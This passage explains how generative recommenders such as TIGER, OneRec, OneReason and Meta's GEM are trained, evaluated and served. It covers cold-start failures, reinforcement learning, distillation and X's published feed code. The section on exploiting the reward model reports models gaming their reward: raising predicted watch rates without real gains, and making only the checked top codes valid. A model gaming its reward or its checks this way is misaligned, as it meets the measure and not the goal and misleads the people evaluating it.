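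Later tests without such a rule gave much worse results. In *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained TIGER on interactions up to a certain date and tested it on later ones. In data from the Chinese social network Weibo, its recall@20 was 40% for items that had appeared in training and 0.09% for new ones. On two of the three Amazon categories, recall on new items rounded to zero. TIGER occasionally found a new item if the tokens in its code, and the sequence that began the code, had appeared in training. It struggled when the code contained a token or combination that had not.

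Earlier tests had made the method look better because they usually hid only the last item in each person's history. That item could still appear in the training data as part of someone else's history, sometimes from a later date.

A reproducibility study by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026), *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, compared eight generative recommenders on toys, short videos and games. On toys, TIGER's recall@10 fell from 7.12% for known items to 0.31% for new ones. A model that wrote titles scored lower on known toys, at 4.16%, but reached 3.12% on new ones, ten times TIGER's result. Models that used arbitrary item numbers found no new items in any of the three datasets. The recommenders had much less trouble with new users, because even a short history consists of known items.

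Zhang and colleagues found that the usual remedies did little for new items. Larger language models brought only modest gains, and adding a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good recommendations, slightly reduced recall. Product quantisation, which encodes separate parts of the embedding independently, worked better than residual codes when the rest of TIGER stayed the same. But DiffGRM, another recommender that uses product quantisation, did worse than TIGER on new items in all three datasets, so the choice of code alone does not determine how well a recommender handles them.

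The exact size of the drop may be unreliable. On known toys, TIGER's results in this study match those in the 2023 paper to four decimal places on two measures, which is surprising for a new run on differently split data. Still, the near-total failure on new items agrees with what Peng and colleagues found.

A prefix tree partly solves this problem. Su and colleagues removed the newest 2% of Amazon products from the training data and tested cases in which one of them was the right answer. Without restrictions, the model's first suggestion was never correct. When a tree allowed only new products, the first suggestion was correct in 4.3% of the beauty cases, against 0.4% for random guessing. So the model learned something useful about new items, but it normally gives familiar codes much higher probabilities. The restriction also makes the task easier by revealing that the answer is new. A feed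 can reserve a few places for new items and fill them with a separate search restricted to them.

Frequent retraining also helps. YouTube trains PLUM on roughly 250 million examples a day, so the model can learn from a video's views by the next day, but the video still has to be shown to its first viewers.

### What makes a good code

In the other reproducibility study, Chen and colleagues tested which design best recommends items already in the training data. They compared eleven generative systems with SASRec, a conventional recommender from 2018 that scores items directly. A different system performed best on each of the three datasets. SASRec found about twice as many of the right short videos as TIGER, with a recall@10 of 3.2% against 1.6%, although TIGER did better on video games. A team should therefore test a good conventional recommender on its own data before rebuilding anything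 around semantic IDs.

Several popular rules of thumb also failed. How evenly items were spread over the entries of the first codebook had almost no correlation with recommendation quality (r = −0.02), though engineers often check evenness because unused entries waste space. Longer codes weren't reliably better either. With product quantisation, recall@10 on video games rose from 4.7% with two tokens to 5.6% with six, then fell to 3.5% with sixteen. Longer codes distinguish items more finely, but they give the model more chances to generate a wrong token, and one is enough to miss the item.

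In Chen and colleagues' test, larger models also sometimes did worse, which seems to conflict with Google's results. At Google, He and colleagues found that recall on YouTube kept improving as they increased the model's size to 900 million active parameters (those used for any one token). The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of their test on a larger set of short videos, the largest model's disadvantage shrank.

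### Checking the codes before launch

The collision rate is the share of items whose full code also belongs to another item. Counting affected items is better than counting distinct codes, which understates the problem. In data from Ding and colleagues, GRID gave 12,101 beauty products 10,619 distinct codes. There were only 12% fewer codes than products, but 20.5% of the products shared a code. Two other methods had collision rates of 7% and below 0.1% on the same products. Teams can lower a high rate with better input embeddings, larger codebooks or another token.

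Engineers have to switch the prefix tree off to measure the share of invalid outputs, since the share is always zero with the tree on. Rajput and colleagues found between 0.1% and 1.6% invalid codes among TIGER's top ten suggestions, and He and colleagues reported less than 5% for PLUM. A sudden rise after an update suggests that the model and the codebooks no longer match. If the tree stays on during testing, this mismatch shows up only as poor recommendations, which are harder to trace.

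New items need a separate test, on data split by date, because an average can hide poor results on them. If recall is 7% on known items and 0.3% on new ones, and new items make up a tenth of the test, overall recall is about 6.3%. That looks acceptable, even though the system almost never recommends anything new. Comparing the result on new items with a simple search for similar titles or embeddings shows whether the codes help with those items.

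## Training one model on language and behaviour

Once every video has a code, a platform can write a user's history as a string of codes and train a recommender to predict the next one, much as a language model learns from text by predicting the next word.

In OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, each entry in the history holds more than the video's name. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it also records the author, the tags, the time, the video's length, how long the user watched, and whether she liked it, shared it or tapped "dislike". The model reads the latest 20 videos, up to 256 that drew a strong response, and a compressed version of a lifelong history that can reach 100,000 videos. It then has to predict the three tokens of the next video's code. Training minimises

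L = −Σ log P(s_j | s_1, …, s_j−1, history),  for j = 1, 2, 3

The model assigns a probability to each of the three tokens in the right code, given the history and any earlier tokens of that code. The loss is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed. It is small when the model gives the right code a high probability. If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole code has a probability of 0.08 and the loss is 2.53. Raising the first probability to 0.4 lowers the loss to 1.83.

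The loss formula is the same as for text, but the data differ. A writer can choose any word, while a viewer can only react to what the feed offers. A hundred videos might also suit the injured runner this evening, but the log contains only one next video, so the loss penalises the model for predicting any of the other 99.

### From HSTU to Meta's ads

Engineers were predicting which item a user would choose next long before they had chatbots. Raja and colleagues trace the idea from GRU4Rec, which processed a browsing session one step at a time, to models such as SASRec, which use the transformer's attention mechanism to weigh all earlier actions against each other. Language models had meanwhile improved predictably as developers added data and computing power, which raised the question of whether models of behaviour would too.

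Meta's HSTU (2024) was an early attempt to build a recommendation model at very large scale, and the paper that introduced it has "trillion-parameter" in its title. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou's OneRec team, credits HSTU with using a transformer in place of the usual series of stages and with exploring how recommendation quality grows with scale. HSTU borrows its method from language models, but it represents items by conventional ID numbers and so doesn't have a language model's knowledge of language.

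In a 2026 engineering post, Meta described using sequence models to rank ads. A large model reads thousands of a user's past actions in advance and stores the result as an embedding. When the user opens the app, a faster model combines this embedding with the user's latest actions and the candidate ad. Meta found that predictions improved log-linearly with computing power, so each doubling improved them by about the same amount. Histories that mixed views, clicks and purchases worked better than histories of a single type of action.

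Meta reported 6% more conversions on Instagram, and 3% more conversions and 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook. It credited these gains to the sequence models "together with" its other modelling work, so outsiders can't tell how much the sequence models contributed.

### Kuaishou's OneRec

Kuaishou went further and tried to replace the separate stages of its recommendation system with OneRec, which takes a user's history and generates the codes of up to 512 videos. In the older system, different models handled retrieval, a first rough ranking and the final ranking. These models had partly conflicting objectives, and more than half of the serving resources went into moving and storing data.

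It first learns from logs. Kuaishou produces about 18 billion training examples a day, and a model with 935 million parameters needed about 100 billion before it stopped improving much. The team then continues this training on live data, leaving out the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time, and adds reinforcement learning. For a random 1% of the users in this data, the model generates 512 videos each, and a reward model scores every one. The reward model predicts several reactions and merges them into a single score for that user. (How to weigh the reactions is a separate choice.) Each video's score r then becomes an advantage:

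A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If three videos score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. Training makes the third video more likely and the first less likely. Training on logs continues alongside this and keeps the model from drifting, as the KL penalty does in assistants. *OneMall* describes a similar setup in Kuaishou's shopping business, where the ranking model supplies the reward.

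Kuaishou tested OneRec, a single model, against its old pipeline for a week on 5% of traffic. When a separate reward model picked the best of OneRec's suggested videos, time spent in the app rose 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. Without that selection, time spent changed by 0.01% and 0.06%, below the 0.1% that the team treats as significant, and likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%.

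Matching the old system was still valuable, because OneRec's operating costs were 10.6% of the traditional pipeline's. Kuaishou extended OneRec to about a quarter of requests. In local services, where people buy from nearby businesses, orders rose 17.9% and OneRec took over all traffic. The gain may have been larger there than in the video feed because the older local-services system had more room for improvement.

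The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a redesign of the first version, which used 97.66% of its computation to read the history and the rest to predict the next video. OneRec-V2 simplified the reading, cut total computation by 94%, and raised time spent by 0.47% and 0.74% over the first version. The report also shows diminishing returns from larger models. Average loss per token fell from 3.57 with 0.1 billion parameters to 3.19 with eight billion, equivalent to narrowing the choice from about 36 equally likely tokens to 24. The last doubling, from four to eight billion, lowered the loss by only 0.01. The team kept the amount of data fixed, so more data might help where a larger model no longer does. Meta, by contrast, sees no sign of saturation in its ads models.

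### What the logs leave out

OneRec's first training data came from the older recommender. Training raises the probability of the videos that system showed and, since probabilities add up to one, lowers the probability of all others. If the runner never saw a series on calf strength, the model learns that people like her don't watch it. The OneRec team calls this a ceiling, because a model that only imitates the old system can't do much better than it.

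An offline test doesn't reveal this problem because its correct answers come from the same logs. A model scores well by imitating those logs, and an original suggestion counts as a miss. The problem appears when a model with excellent offline scores makes no difference in a live test.

Reinforcement learning helps because the model gets a score for videos that the old system didn't show. But the reward model also learned from the old logs, so its scores for unfamiliar videos are guesses. Users' real reactions are better evidence. An experiment for OneRec-V2 compared a model trained on reactions to the old pipeline's videos with one trained on a mixture that included reactions to OneRec's own suggestions, using about the same number of examples. On Kuaishou, the first raised time spent by 0.17% but reduced comments by 5%, while the second raised time spent by 0.23% and comments by 6.4%. Collecting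 these reactions requires showing users the new model's suggestions before anybody knows how good they are. Kuaishou could do this only because OneRec already served a quarter of its traffic. Training on reactions to the model's own suggestions also tightens the feedback loop.

Logs also favour popular items. A clip that ten million people watched is the correct prediction in ten million training examples, while a good pottery lesson may be correct in only fifty. When a user's history gives little information about their interests, the clip is the safer guess. A team can detect this bias by checking what share of views goes to the most popular 1% of items and whether users with different interests get similar lists.

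Without a filter, Kuaishou's OneRec showed significantly more videos from viral content farms than the company wanted. These accounts mostly repost and cut up existing videos. The team reduced the reward for their videos whenever the videos' share passed a set limit, which cut their exposure by 9.6% while watch time and time spent stayed stable. Someone has to define the category and set the limit, and the method penalises a viral video even when it is the best choice for a particular user.

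Reinforcement learning can make the narrowing worse by concentrating probability on a few confident suggestions. In a later model, OneReason, the team therefore multiplied the reward by a measure of how many different first tokens appeared across the suggested codes. The team also trained the model further on its own successful suggestions. This further training helped the model find more of the right items in long lists, but for products and live streams it often failed to improve the top suggestion or made it worse.

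### Exploiting the reward model

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning gets its reward from a prediction of what users will do, so it can raise the reward without changing what they do. In one OneRec experiment, the reward was the predicted chance that a user would properly watch a video. When the model learned from its own latest suggestions instead of an earlier version's, the predicted rate rose 5.6%. The gain in time spent, compared with the old system, rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team attributed the gap between predicted and live results to slight reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward.

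In a simpler case, more than half of the codes that OneRec generated after reinforcement learning matched no video, because training against poor suggestions had also made valid codes no more probable than invalid ones. The team added a reward for valid codes and at first checked the five most probable of every 128. Those five soon became valid every time, but the share of valid codes among all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned only to satisfy the check. When the team checked five random codes instead, the model learned the intended behaviour and the overall share reached 95%.

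OneRec-V2 replaced the predicted reward with one based on users' real behaviour. Users spend more minutes on long videos than on short ones, so the system compares each viewing with the user's past viewings of similar-length videos. The top quarter of viewings count as positive, an explicit "dislike" counts as negative, and training ignores the rest.

Rewards based on user feedback only partly avoid reward hacking, despite the report's claim that they avoid it. They remove the reward model's errors, but watch time is still a proxy, so a recommender can still learn to find videos that people finish and regret. In a live test on Kuaishou, time spent rose 0.30% with real feedback and 0.27% with the reward model, but comments rose 0.9% with real feedback and 15.5% with the reward model. Real feedback also exists only for videos that users have already seen.

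### Adding language

The first OneRec reads codes and reactions, and its developers listed its lack of connection to language models as a limitation. *OneRec-Think* (2025) added this connection by training one model on both text and codes. The model can describe what a user seems to want before it writes the code of a video. For the runner, it might write that she is returning after a break and could use strengthening exercises.

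OneReason, the 2026 successor, started from Qwen3, an open language model with eight billion parameters, and added tokens for item codes to its vocabulary. The team then trained it on 578 billion tokens to connect the codes with language. The model learned to describe an item from its code, to find the code from a description, and to explain in words why people move from one item to another. In some user histories, text replaced part of the codes, so the model had to use both text and codes. The team then trained it on examples of written reasoning and with reinforcement learning, first in each area (videos, products, ads and live streams) and then in all four together.

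Such training can destroy what the language model knew, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. OneReason tested this using LC-Rec, an earlier method, to train Qwen3 only on recommendation and caption tasks. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 66% to 10%, roughly what guessing would achieve. On school mathematics problems it fell from 93% to 14%. The loss can go unnoticed in a recommender that only writes codes, but it becomes obvious when the same model has to explain a choice or talk to the user.

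The usual remedy is to keep general text in the training data. The OneReason team did this while connecting codes with text, and again while training on examples of written reasoning, where it mixed in about 1.5 million general questions and answers. The finished model scored 72% on MMLU-Pro when it could reason first, almost the same as Qwen3. When it answered directly, it scored 60% against Qwen3's 66%, so some loss remained. This approach also requires computing time for training on mathematics and code that no viewer will see. The training method matters too. In *ReRec* (2026), a paper on recommendation assistants, training on example answers reduced a model's knowledge score by 80% and its reasoning score by 15.7%. Reinforcement learning caused little loss of general ability and raised the reasoning score by 21.6%.

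A model that ranks a written list of candidates may place an item higher because it is listed first or last. Engineers can check for this by shuffling the list and running the model again. If a calf-strength video comes first in one run and sixth in the next, its position is influencing the result. Shuffling the lists during training should weaken the effect. Averaging the results of several orders weakens it further, but five orders take about five times the computation. A team can also score each candidate in a separate prompt, which removes the order but prevents the model from comparing candidates directly. OneRec and its successors avoid this bias when they generate codes, because they receive no list of candidates.

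### Whether knowledge and reasoning help

OneReason compared several types of model on the same task. Each model read a user's history and suggested 64 items in one area. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one suggestion was right.

| Model | Videos | Products | Ads | Live streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.03 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| HSTU | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.79 | 2.32 |
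| GPT-5.4, without training on the task | 0.24 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 7.20 |
| TIGER | 0.88 | 0.21 | 7.65 | 2.32 |
| LC-Rec, built on Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.06 | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| LC-Rec, built on OneReason's pre-trained model | 1.49 | 3.95 | 15.85 | 19.32 |
| OneReason, answering directly | 2.08 | 5.20 | 17.56 | 21.01 |
| OneReason, reasoning first | 2.41 | 5.47 | 17.78 | 21.10 |

World knowledge alone didn't help much. LC-Rec on Qwen3-8B did worse in all four areas than TIGER, which doesn't start from a general language model. GPT-5.4 beat HSTU in three areas but fell far behind OneReason. LC-Rec did far better when it started from OneReason's pre-trained model, which had learned to connect codes with text. That model had also been trained on a lot of user behaviour, so the improvement isn't due to language alone.

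The comparison with SASRec and HSTU favours OneReason because those two models identify items by number, and a third of the right answers were items they had never seen in training. The figure for OneReason's codes was 12%. By a rough calculation, leaving out the unseen items would raise HSTU's result on live streams from 2.3% to about 3.5%, so new items explain only part of the gap. But OneReason's developers ran all the tests themselves, and the results are weak evidence of how it would perform with established items on a platform with a well-tuned conventional model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, SASRec beat TIGER on short videos.

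The evidence for written reasoning is even weaker. *OneRec-Think* reported that suggested items matched the reasoning even when the model generated them from an unfinished text, and concluded that the reasoning guided the choice. But the text and the items could match because both reflect the same user history. A more direct test would be to swap in reasoning about a different interest and check whether the suggestions change. According to the *OneReason Technical Report*, reasoning gave OneRec-Think and the next model, OpenOneRec, no significant advantage on recommendation benchmarks.

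OneReason had the same difficulty at first. Before reinforcement learning, reasoning reduced its success on products from 3.9% to 2.2%. One explanation, which the team takes from another study, is that a long text draws the model towards general language patterns and away from the evidence in the codes. After the full training, reasoning gave better results than direct answers, but only by about 16% for videos, 5% for products, 1% for ads and 0.4% for live streams. The published figures have no margins of error. The model also has to write the reasoning before it can produce a three-token code.

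Written reasoning may be more useful in training data than as a step before each answer. The team replaced part of the ordinary training data with examples that included written reasoning, kept the total number of tokens the same, and had the model answer directly. The success rate rose from 4.4% to 4.9% for products and from 18.1% to 20.3% for live streams. It also rose for videos but fell slightly for ads. A platform could gain this benefit without making users wait for the model to write out its reasoning.

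*Think Before Recommend* (2025) describes a recommender that takes extra computing steps without generating text. It reports that these steps could raise the ceiling on performance by up to 50%, but that figure assumes choosing the best number of steps after seeing the right answer, which no live system can do.

Kuaishou has also tested OneReason live, in part of its advertising for local services. Over ten days, revenue rose 8.2% when OneReason both suggested ads and passed its predictions to OneRec. The number of ads shown rose 10.3%, so revenue per ad fell by about 2%. Because the control group kept the existing system, the results combine any effect of reasoning with the effects of a larger model, new training data and an additional source of candidates. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kuaishou would have to run the same model with and without it on live traffic.

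## Fitting the model into the time and computing budget

Longer histories, larger models and written reasoning all take time, and a feed has only a fraction of a second to rank its items. *Efficient AI in Practice* (Behdin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at LinkedIn of an eight-billion-parameter language model on an Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI work. With prompts that averaged 3,800 tokens, the model typically took 0.14 seconds to produce its first token and 0.01 seconds for each further one. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes a little over two seconds. A chatbot's user can start reading before the answer is complete, but a feed can't show anything until the ranking is finished.

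A ranker saves most of this time by not generating text. It can ask the model whether the user will click and use the probability of the token "yes" as the score. Almost all of the remaining time goes to processing the prompt, which the system has to do for every candidate.

### Processing the history once

Suppose a ranker has 1,000 candidates of 10 tokens each and a user history of 2,000 tokens. If it processes the history again with each candidate, it handles

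1,000 × (2,000 + 10) = 2,010,000 tokens

If it processes the history once and then each candidate, it handles

2,000 + 1,000 × 10 = 12,000 tokens

which is about 168 times fewer. For a rough idea of the time, assume that the model performs 10 billion operations per token and that a chip completes 350 trillion useful operations a second. One chip would then need 57 seconds for the first method and 0.34 seconds for the second. If two billion people each refresh their feed ten times a day, the platform receives about 230,000 requests a second. The second method would keep about 79,000 chips busy on average, and the first about 13 million.

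For every token, a transformer computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers it uses when processing later tokens. If the history comes first and its keys and values can't depend on later tokens, they are the same whichever candidate follows. The system can therefore compute them once, store them in a KV cache and reuse them for every candidate. *PinFM* (2025) describes this arrangement at Pinterest.

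Each candidate still has to be compared with the whole history, so this part of the work shrinks less. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, give formulas for it. With N candidates of c tokens and a history of H tokens, the number of comparisons is proportional to

N(H + c)²  without sharing
H² + N(2Hc + c²)  with sharing

In the example, it falls from about 4 billion to 44 million, a factor of 92. The benefit also depends on how much of the prompt is shared. In one of LinkedIn's search tests, the shared part had 50 tokens and each item had 150, and sharing increased the number of items scored per second by only 25%.

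The drawback is that the model has to finish representing the history before it sees a candidate. When the candidate is a calf-strengthening video, the model can still draw on the physiotherapist's plan that the injured runner watched, but it can't reconsider what that plan and her other two videos have in common in light of the new video. *MELODI* (2026) points out that a transformer which adds the candidate to the history and processes them together has no complete part to reuse for other candidates.

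Some rankers also search a user's long history for actions related to each candidate, such as past shoe purchases when the candidate is a shoe ad. The results differ between candidates, so they can't come from the shared cache. *OneTrans* (2025) condenses the results for each candidate into a short summary that accompanies that candidate.

### Teaching smaller models

In distillation, a large "teacher" model trains a small "student", and only the student serves users. Like the judge that Tencent runs during training, the teacher adds nothing to the time a user waits. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising

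Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability that the teacher gives to outcome i and q_i is the student's. Suppose the runner skipped a video that the teacher gave a 30% chance of being finished. The log records only the skip, which would push the student's prediction towards zero. The teacher's 30% contains the extra information that the video was a fairly good match. If the student predicts 10%, its loss is 0.15, and the loss reaches zero when it also predicts 30%.

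Behdin and colleagues used distillation to shrink the model behind 360Brew, LinkedIn's text-prompted ranker. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random item that drew a reaction higher than a random item that didn't. A student with eight billion parameters lost 0.06% of the teacher's AUC, and one with three billion lost 0.15%. When the team trained the same models only on recorded reactions, the losses were 0.62% and 1.21%. The team then cut the three-billion model to 2.1 billion parameters by removing parts that contributed little, and distilled it again with almost no further loss. These figures are averages over LinkedIn's tasks, so a student could do noticeably worse on rare cases.

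### GEM, Meta's teacher for ads

GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model) is the teacher model behind Meta's advertising system. Despite the name, its main task is to predict reactions such as clicks and conversions. Meta trains it on ad content and on people's behaviour with both ads and unpaid posts, including histories of up to thousands of events. GEM processes these histories separately from facts such as age, location and ad format, then combines the two in further layers. Most of its trillions of parameters are in embedding tables, and the network that combines the embeddings has billions more.

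Meta transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve particular parts of its apps. It does this directly for the major ones and through intermediate models in each area for others. Besides distillation, Meta trains features the smaller models can use and lets them reuse some of GEM's components. Meta says the combination is twice as effective as standard distillation but does not explain how it measured this.

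A teacher's predictions can be out of date by the time a student learns from them. If GEM, the teacher, predicts that 2% of people will buy after seeing an ad, and a holiday has just raised the true rate to 3%, the student learns the old rate. Meta therefore uses a small component, the Student Adapter, to correct the teacher's predictions with the latest outcomes. Meta also keeps training GEM on new data. It credited GEM with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025, but gave no margins of error or details of the comparison.

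GEM trains on several thousand chips and uses 20–25% of their theoretical computing capacity. This is twice the previous share, and Meta also quadrupled the total computation within a year. The share equals the fraction of capacity the model uses on a single chip multiplied by the fraction of that speed it keeps when thousands of chips work together. For example, using 30% on one chip and keeping 75% of that speed across the cluster would give 22.5%.

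Meta doesn't give a comparable figure for language models, but it explains why software and chips designed for them are a poor fit for GEM. Developers can train a language model on sequences of equal length. GEM's histories range from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens, and filling the short ones with blanks would waste up to half the computation. Without blanks, the busiest chip had about 15% more work than the average at each step, and the others had to wait for it. Meta reduced the imbalance by grouping long histories with short ones.

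Other parts of the model move a lot of data but do little arithmetic with it, which leaves the chips' calculating units idle. The chips also have to exchange data from the huge embedding tables, which adds to the running time when it doesn't overlap with computation.

In some layers, Meta divided histories into blocks of 64 tokens and compared tokens only within their own block. For a history of 10,000 tokens, this cuts the comparisons in each of those layers from 100 million to 640,000. According to Meta, the change preserved the model's quality.

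### Using fewer bits per number

Engineers can also store a model's numbers less precisely. Replacing 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones halves the memory needed and doubles the theoretical speed of recent chips. But one common 8-bit format has no value between 1 and 1.125, so numbers in between are rounded to one or the other. Scaling each group of numbers before storing it limits the rounding error.

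Lower-precision numbers often speed up a model less in practice than in theory. Behdin and colleagues found that 8-bit numbers reduced the eight-billion-parameter model's time to the first token from 136 to 122 milliseconds on the H100 chip, and from 332 to 227 milliseconds on the older A100. Storing only the model's parameters in four bits raised the A100's time to 389 milliseconds, although each later token took less time. This could suit a chatbot that writes long answers, but it would slow down a ranker that needs only the first token.

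Meta found that GEM's predictions of clicks and conversions are very sensitive to small numerical changes, so it uses low precision in the parts of the model that gain most from it and keeps 16-bit precision where going lower would hurt quality.

### Computing results in advance

A platform can process the items it ranks before a user searches, as LinkedIn does for jobs and profiles. Borisyuk and colleagues began with a 600-million-parameter model that read the full text and scored 290 items a second on one chip, or about one search a second at 250 candidates per search. They raised the rate to 2,200 items a second by having a larger model write short summaries in advance and reducing the ranker to 375 million parameters. A second design replaced each item's text with a few stored embeddings and scored 22,000 items a second, or about 88 searches. On job search, NDCG@10, which measures how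 near the top the best results appear, fell from 0.943 with full text to 0.924 with embeddings.

User histories are harder to prepare because they change with every action. The system in *SepLRM* (2026) can either compute the history's keys and values when the request arrives, which keeps them current, or load a stored copy, which takes less computation but is only as recent as its last update. The system in *SequenceO1* (2026) compresses a history of up to 100,000 actions and keeps the result for an hour. It can reuse a stored result for about 60% of requests. It processes the user's most recent actions separately for each request, so the runner's latest searches can still affect her feed.

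A feed needs a separate cache for each user and has to keep it between visits, whereas many users of a chatbot can share one cached set of instructions. According to *MTServe* (2026), moving these per-user caches in and out of a chip's memory can stall the whole service.

Engineers also cannot assemble a new prompt from stored pieces without modifying them, because the keys and values of a user profile depend on what came before it in the original prompt. In tests for *KVUse* (2026), reusing them unchanged in other prompts lowered NDCG@10 by 20–30%. The paper concludes that the stored pieces must be adapted to work in different contexts.

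### Spending more on some requests

Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, introduced on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025, combines several of these methods to rank ads while the user waits. It computes the user's signals once per request and shares them across all candidate ads. It uses 8-bit numbers only in layers that tolerate them, and spreads embedding tables with around a trillion parameters over several chips. The model performs on the order of 10 billion operations per token and responds in about 100 milliseconds. It uses 35% of the chips' theoretical capacity, but this figure isn't directly comparable with GEM's training figure because serving avoids much of the communication that training requires.

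The "adaptive" part is a router that chooses a larger or smaller model for each request based on the person's context and apparent intent. Someone comparing running shoes might get a larger model than someone scrolling past ads. Meta hasn't published its routing rules. If a platform routed requests by expected revenue, the people least likely to buy would get the weakest predictions.

Meta reported a 3% rise in ad conversions and a 5% rise in click-through rate "for targeted users", but didn't say who those users were or how many there were. If they accounted for a fifth of conversions and nothing changed for anyone else, total conversions would rise by only 0.6%. In October 2026, Meta announced larger gains on Facebook of 8.3% in ad clicks and 15.7% in conversions, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. The company credited its ad models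 and AI-driven understanding of users together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the Adaptive Ranking Model.

LinkedIn's search keeps the same model but scores fewer candidates at busy times, cutting the average from 250 to 130, which nearly halves the computation per search. The disadvantage is that a good result ranked 200th by retrieval then can't move up.

### Signs of an overstretched system

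The first problem users notice is often that recommendations reflect outdated interests. A runner who searches for help with a calf strain may still get sprint sessions when she refreshes her feed, because the ranker is using a copy of her history from that morning. Her feed may be fine by evening, so daily averages can miss the problem. Engineers can find it by recording the age of the stored history with each request and comparing results for fresh and old copies.

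Timeouts are easy to underestimate because most requests are fast. Suppose a feed depends on ten services and each is too slow in 1% of requests. If the delays are independent, 9.6% of requests will encounter at least one slow service. The platform then has to omit something, such as the results of one search, or use an older and simpler model. The user still gets a full feed, so the problem may go unreported. The platform may also make such reductions deliberately. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta prevents overload by reducing features in a controlled way.

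Quality can also differ between groups of users. According to *LANTERN* (2025), LinkedIn has a feature that tells people how well they fit a job, and it uses a 0.4-billion-parameter model for mostly English traffic and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for other languages. Such a split can raise or lower both accuracy and speed for either group. To detect these differences, a team has to break down its results by language, time of day, device and length of history.

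Fallbacks can also distort an A/B test. If the old model answers 20% of the requests in the group that is supposed to get the new one, a true improvement of 1% will look like 0.8%. A test can also overstate the benefit of a full launch if it runs smoothly on spare chips with 5% of users, but the launch overloads the chips and sends many requests back to the old model. Recording which model produced each feed lets the team tell whether a poor result came from a weak model or from one that often failed to respond in time.

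## Choosing which reactions the ranking rewards

A ranker predicts reactions to a post, but the platform decides how much each reaction counts towards the post's place in the feed. Most platforms do not disclose this. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its feed's code. It first did so in 2023, then released the code of a new system in January 2026 and added to it in May and August.

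### From candidates to a score

The new system fills "For You", the feed people see when they open the app. X (2026) describes two main sources of posts in its xai-org/x-algorithm repository. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix uses the usual embedding search to find posts from other accounts. The injured runner would get her running club's posts from Thunder and a stranger's advice on calf strains from Phoenix.

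Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and posts that come from accounts she has blocked or contain words she has muted. The rest go to a ranking model, also called Phoenix. This transformer uses her history of likes, replies and other actions to estimate how likely she is to react to each post in various ways. X's description lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, tapping "not interested", and blocking or reporting the author. The model can compare a post with her history but not with the other candidates, so the other candidates don't affect its predictions for that post.

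The system then combines the predictions:

Final score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Other rules lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjust the scores of posts from strangers. The system then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and checks them once more for problems such as spam and violence.

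X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and that the system relies mainly on the transformer. This describes how the system predicts reactions, but people still choose how much weight each reaction gets in the ranking.

### A ranker with a chatbot's architecture

According to the repository's notes on Phoenix (X, 2026), the sample code takes its transformer architecture from Grok-1, an openly released model, and adapts it with different inputs and the rule that keeps candidates apart. This is a narrower claim than the one commentators often make, that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now ranks posts on X.

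Grok uses that architecture to predict the next token, while Phoenix uses it to predict likes, replies and other reactions from embeddings of a user's history and a set of posts. Phoenix can't hold a conversation or explain its ranking, and sharing Grok's architecture doesn't give it Grok's knowledge of the world. The small trained version that X released in May has only two transformer layers.

X does use AI models to interpret posts elsewhere in the system. A service called Grox does the labelling described earlier, sorting posts into categories and looking for spam and violations of X's rules. Changing how a model labels posts could therefore change the ranking, but changing how Grok talks to people would not by itself do so.

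### What outsiders can check

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that on January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish within seven days all the code that recommends posts and ads, and to repeat the release every four weeks. The code appeared on January 20, and the repository's description dates the next update to May 15.

The January release left out the weights in the scoring formula and the trained model. X said it had removed the scoring weights "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University said that using the release for an audit was "not really possible at all". Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz pointed out that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the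 training data, because a model trained on biased data may remain biased regardless of the rest of the code.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, said in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that a preference for certain content no longer has to be written into the code as a rule, because the model can learn from users' reactions that anger keeps people on the platform. He argued that this gives X a right-wing slant. Nobody can confirm or refute that from the published code, since any such slant would be in the trained model.

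The May release included a small trained model and a program to run it, so outsiders could see the process working. But a model of that size may rank posts quite differently from the live one. In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire code after a security review and to let third parties check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

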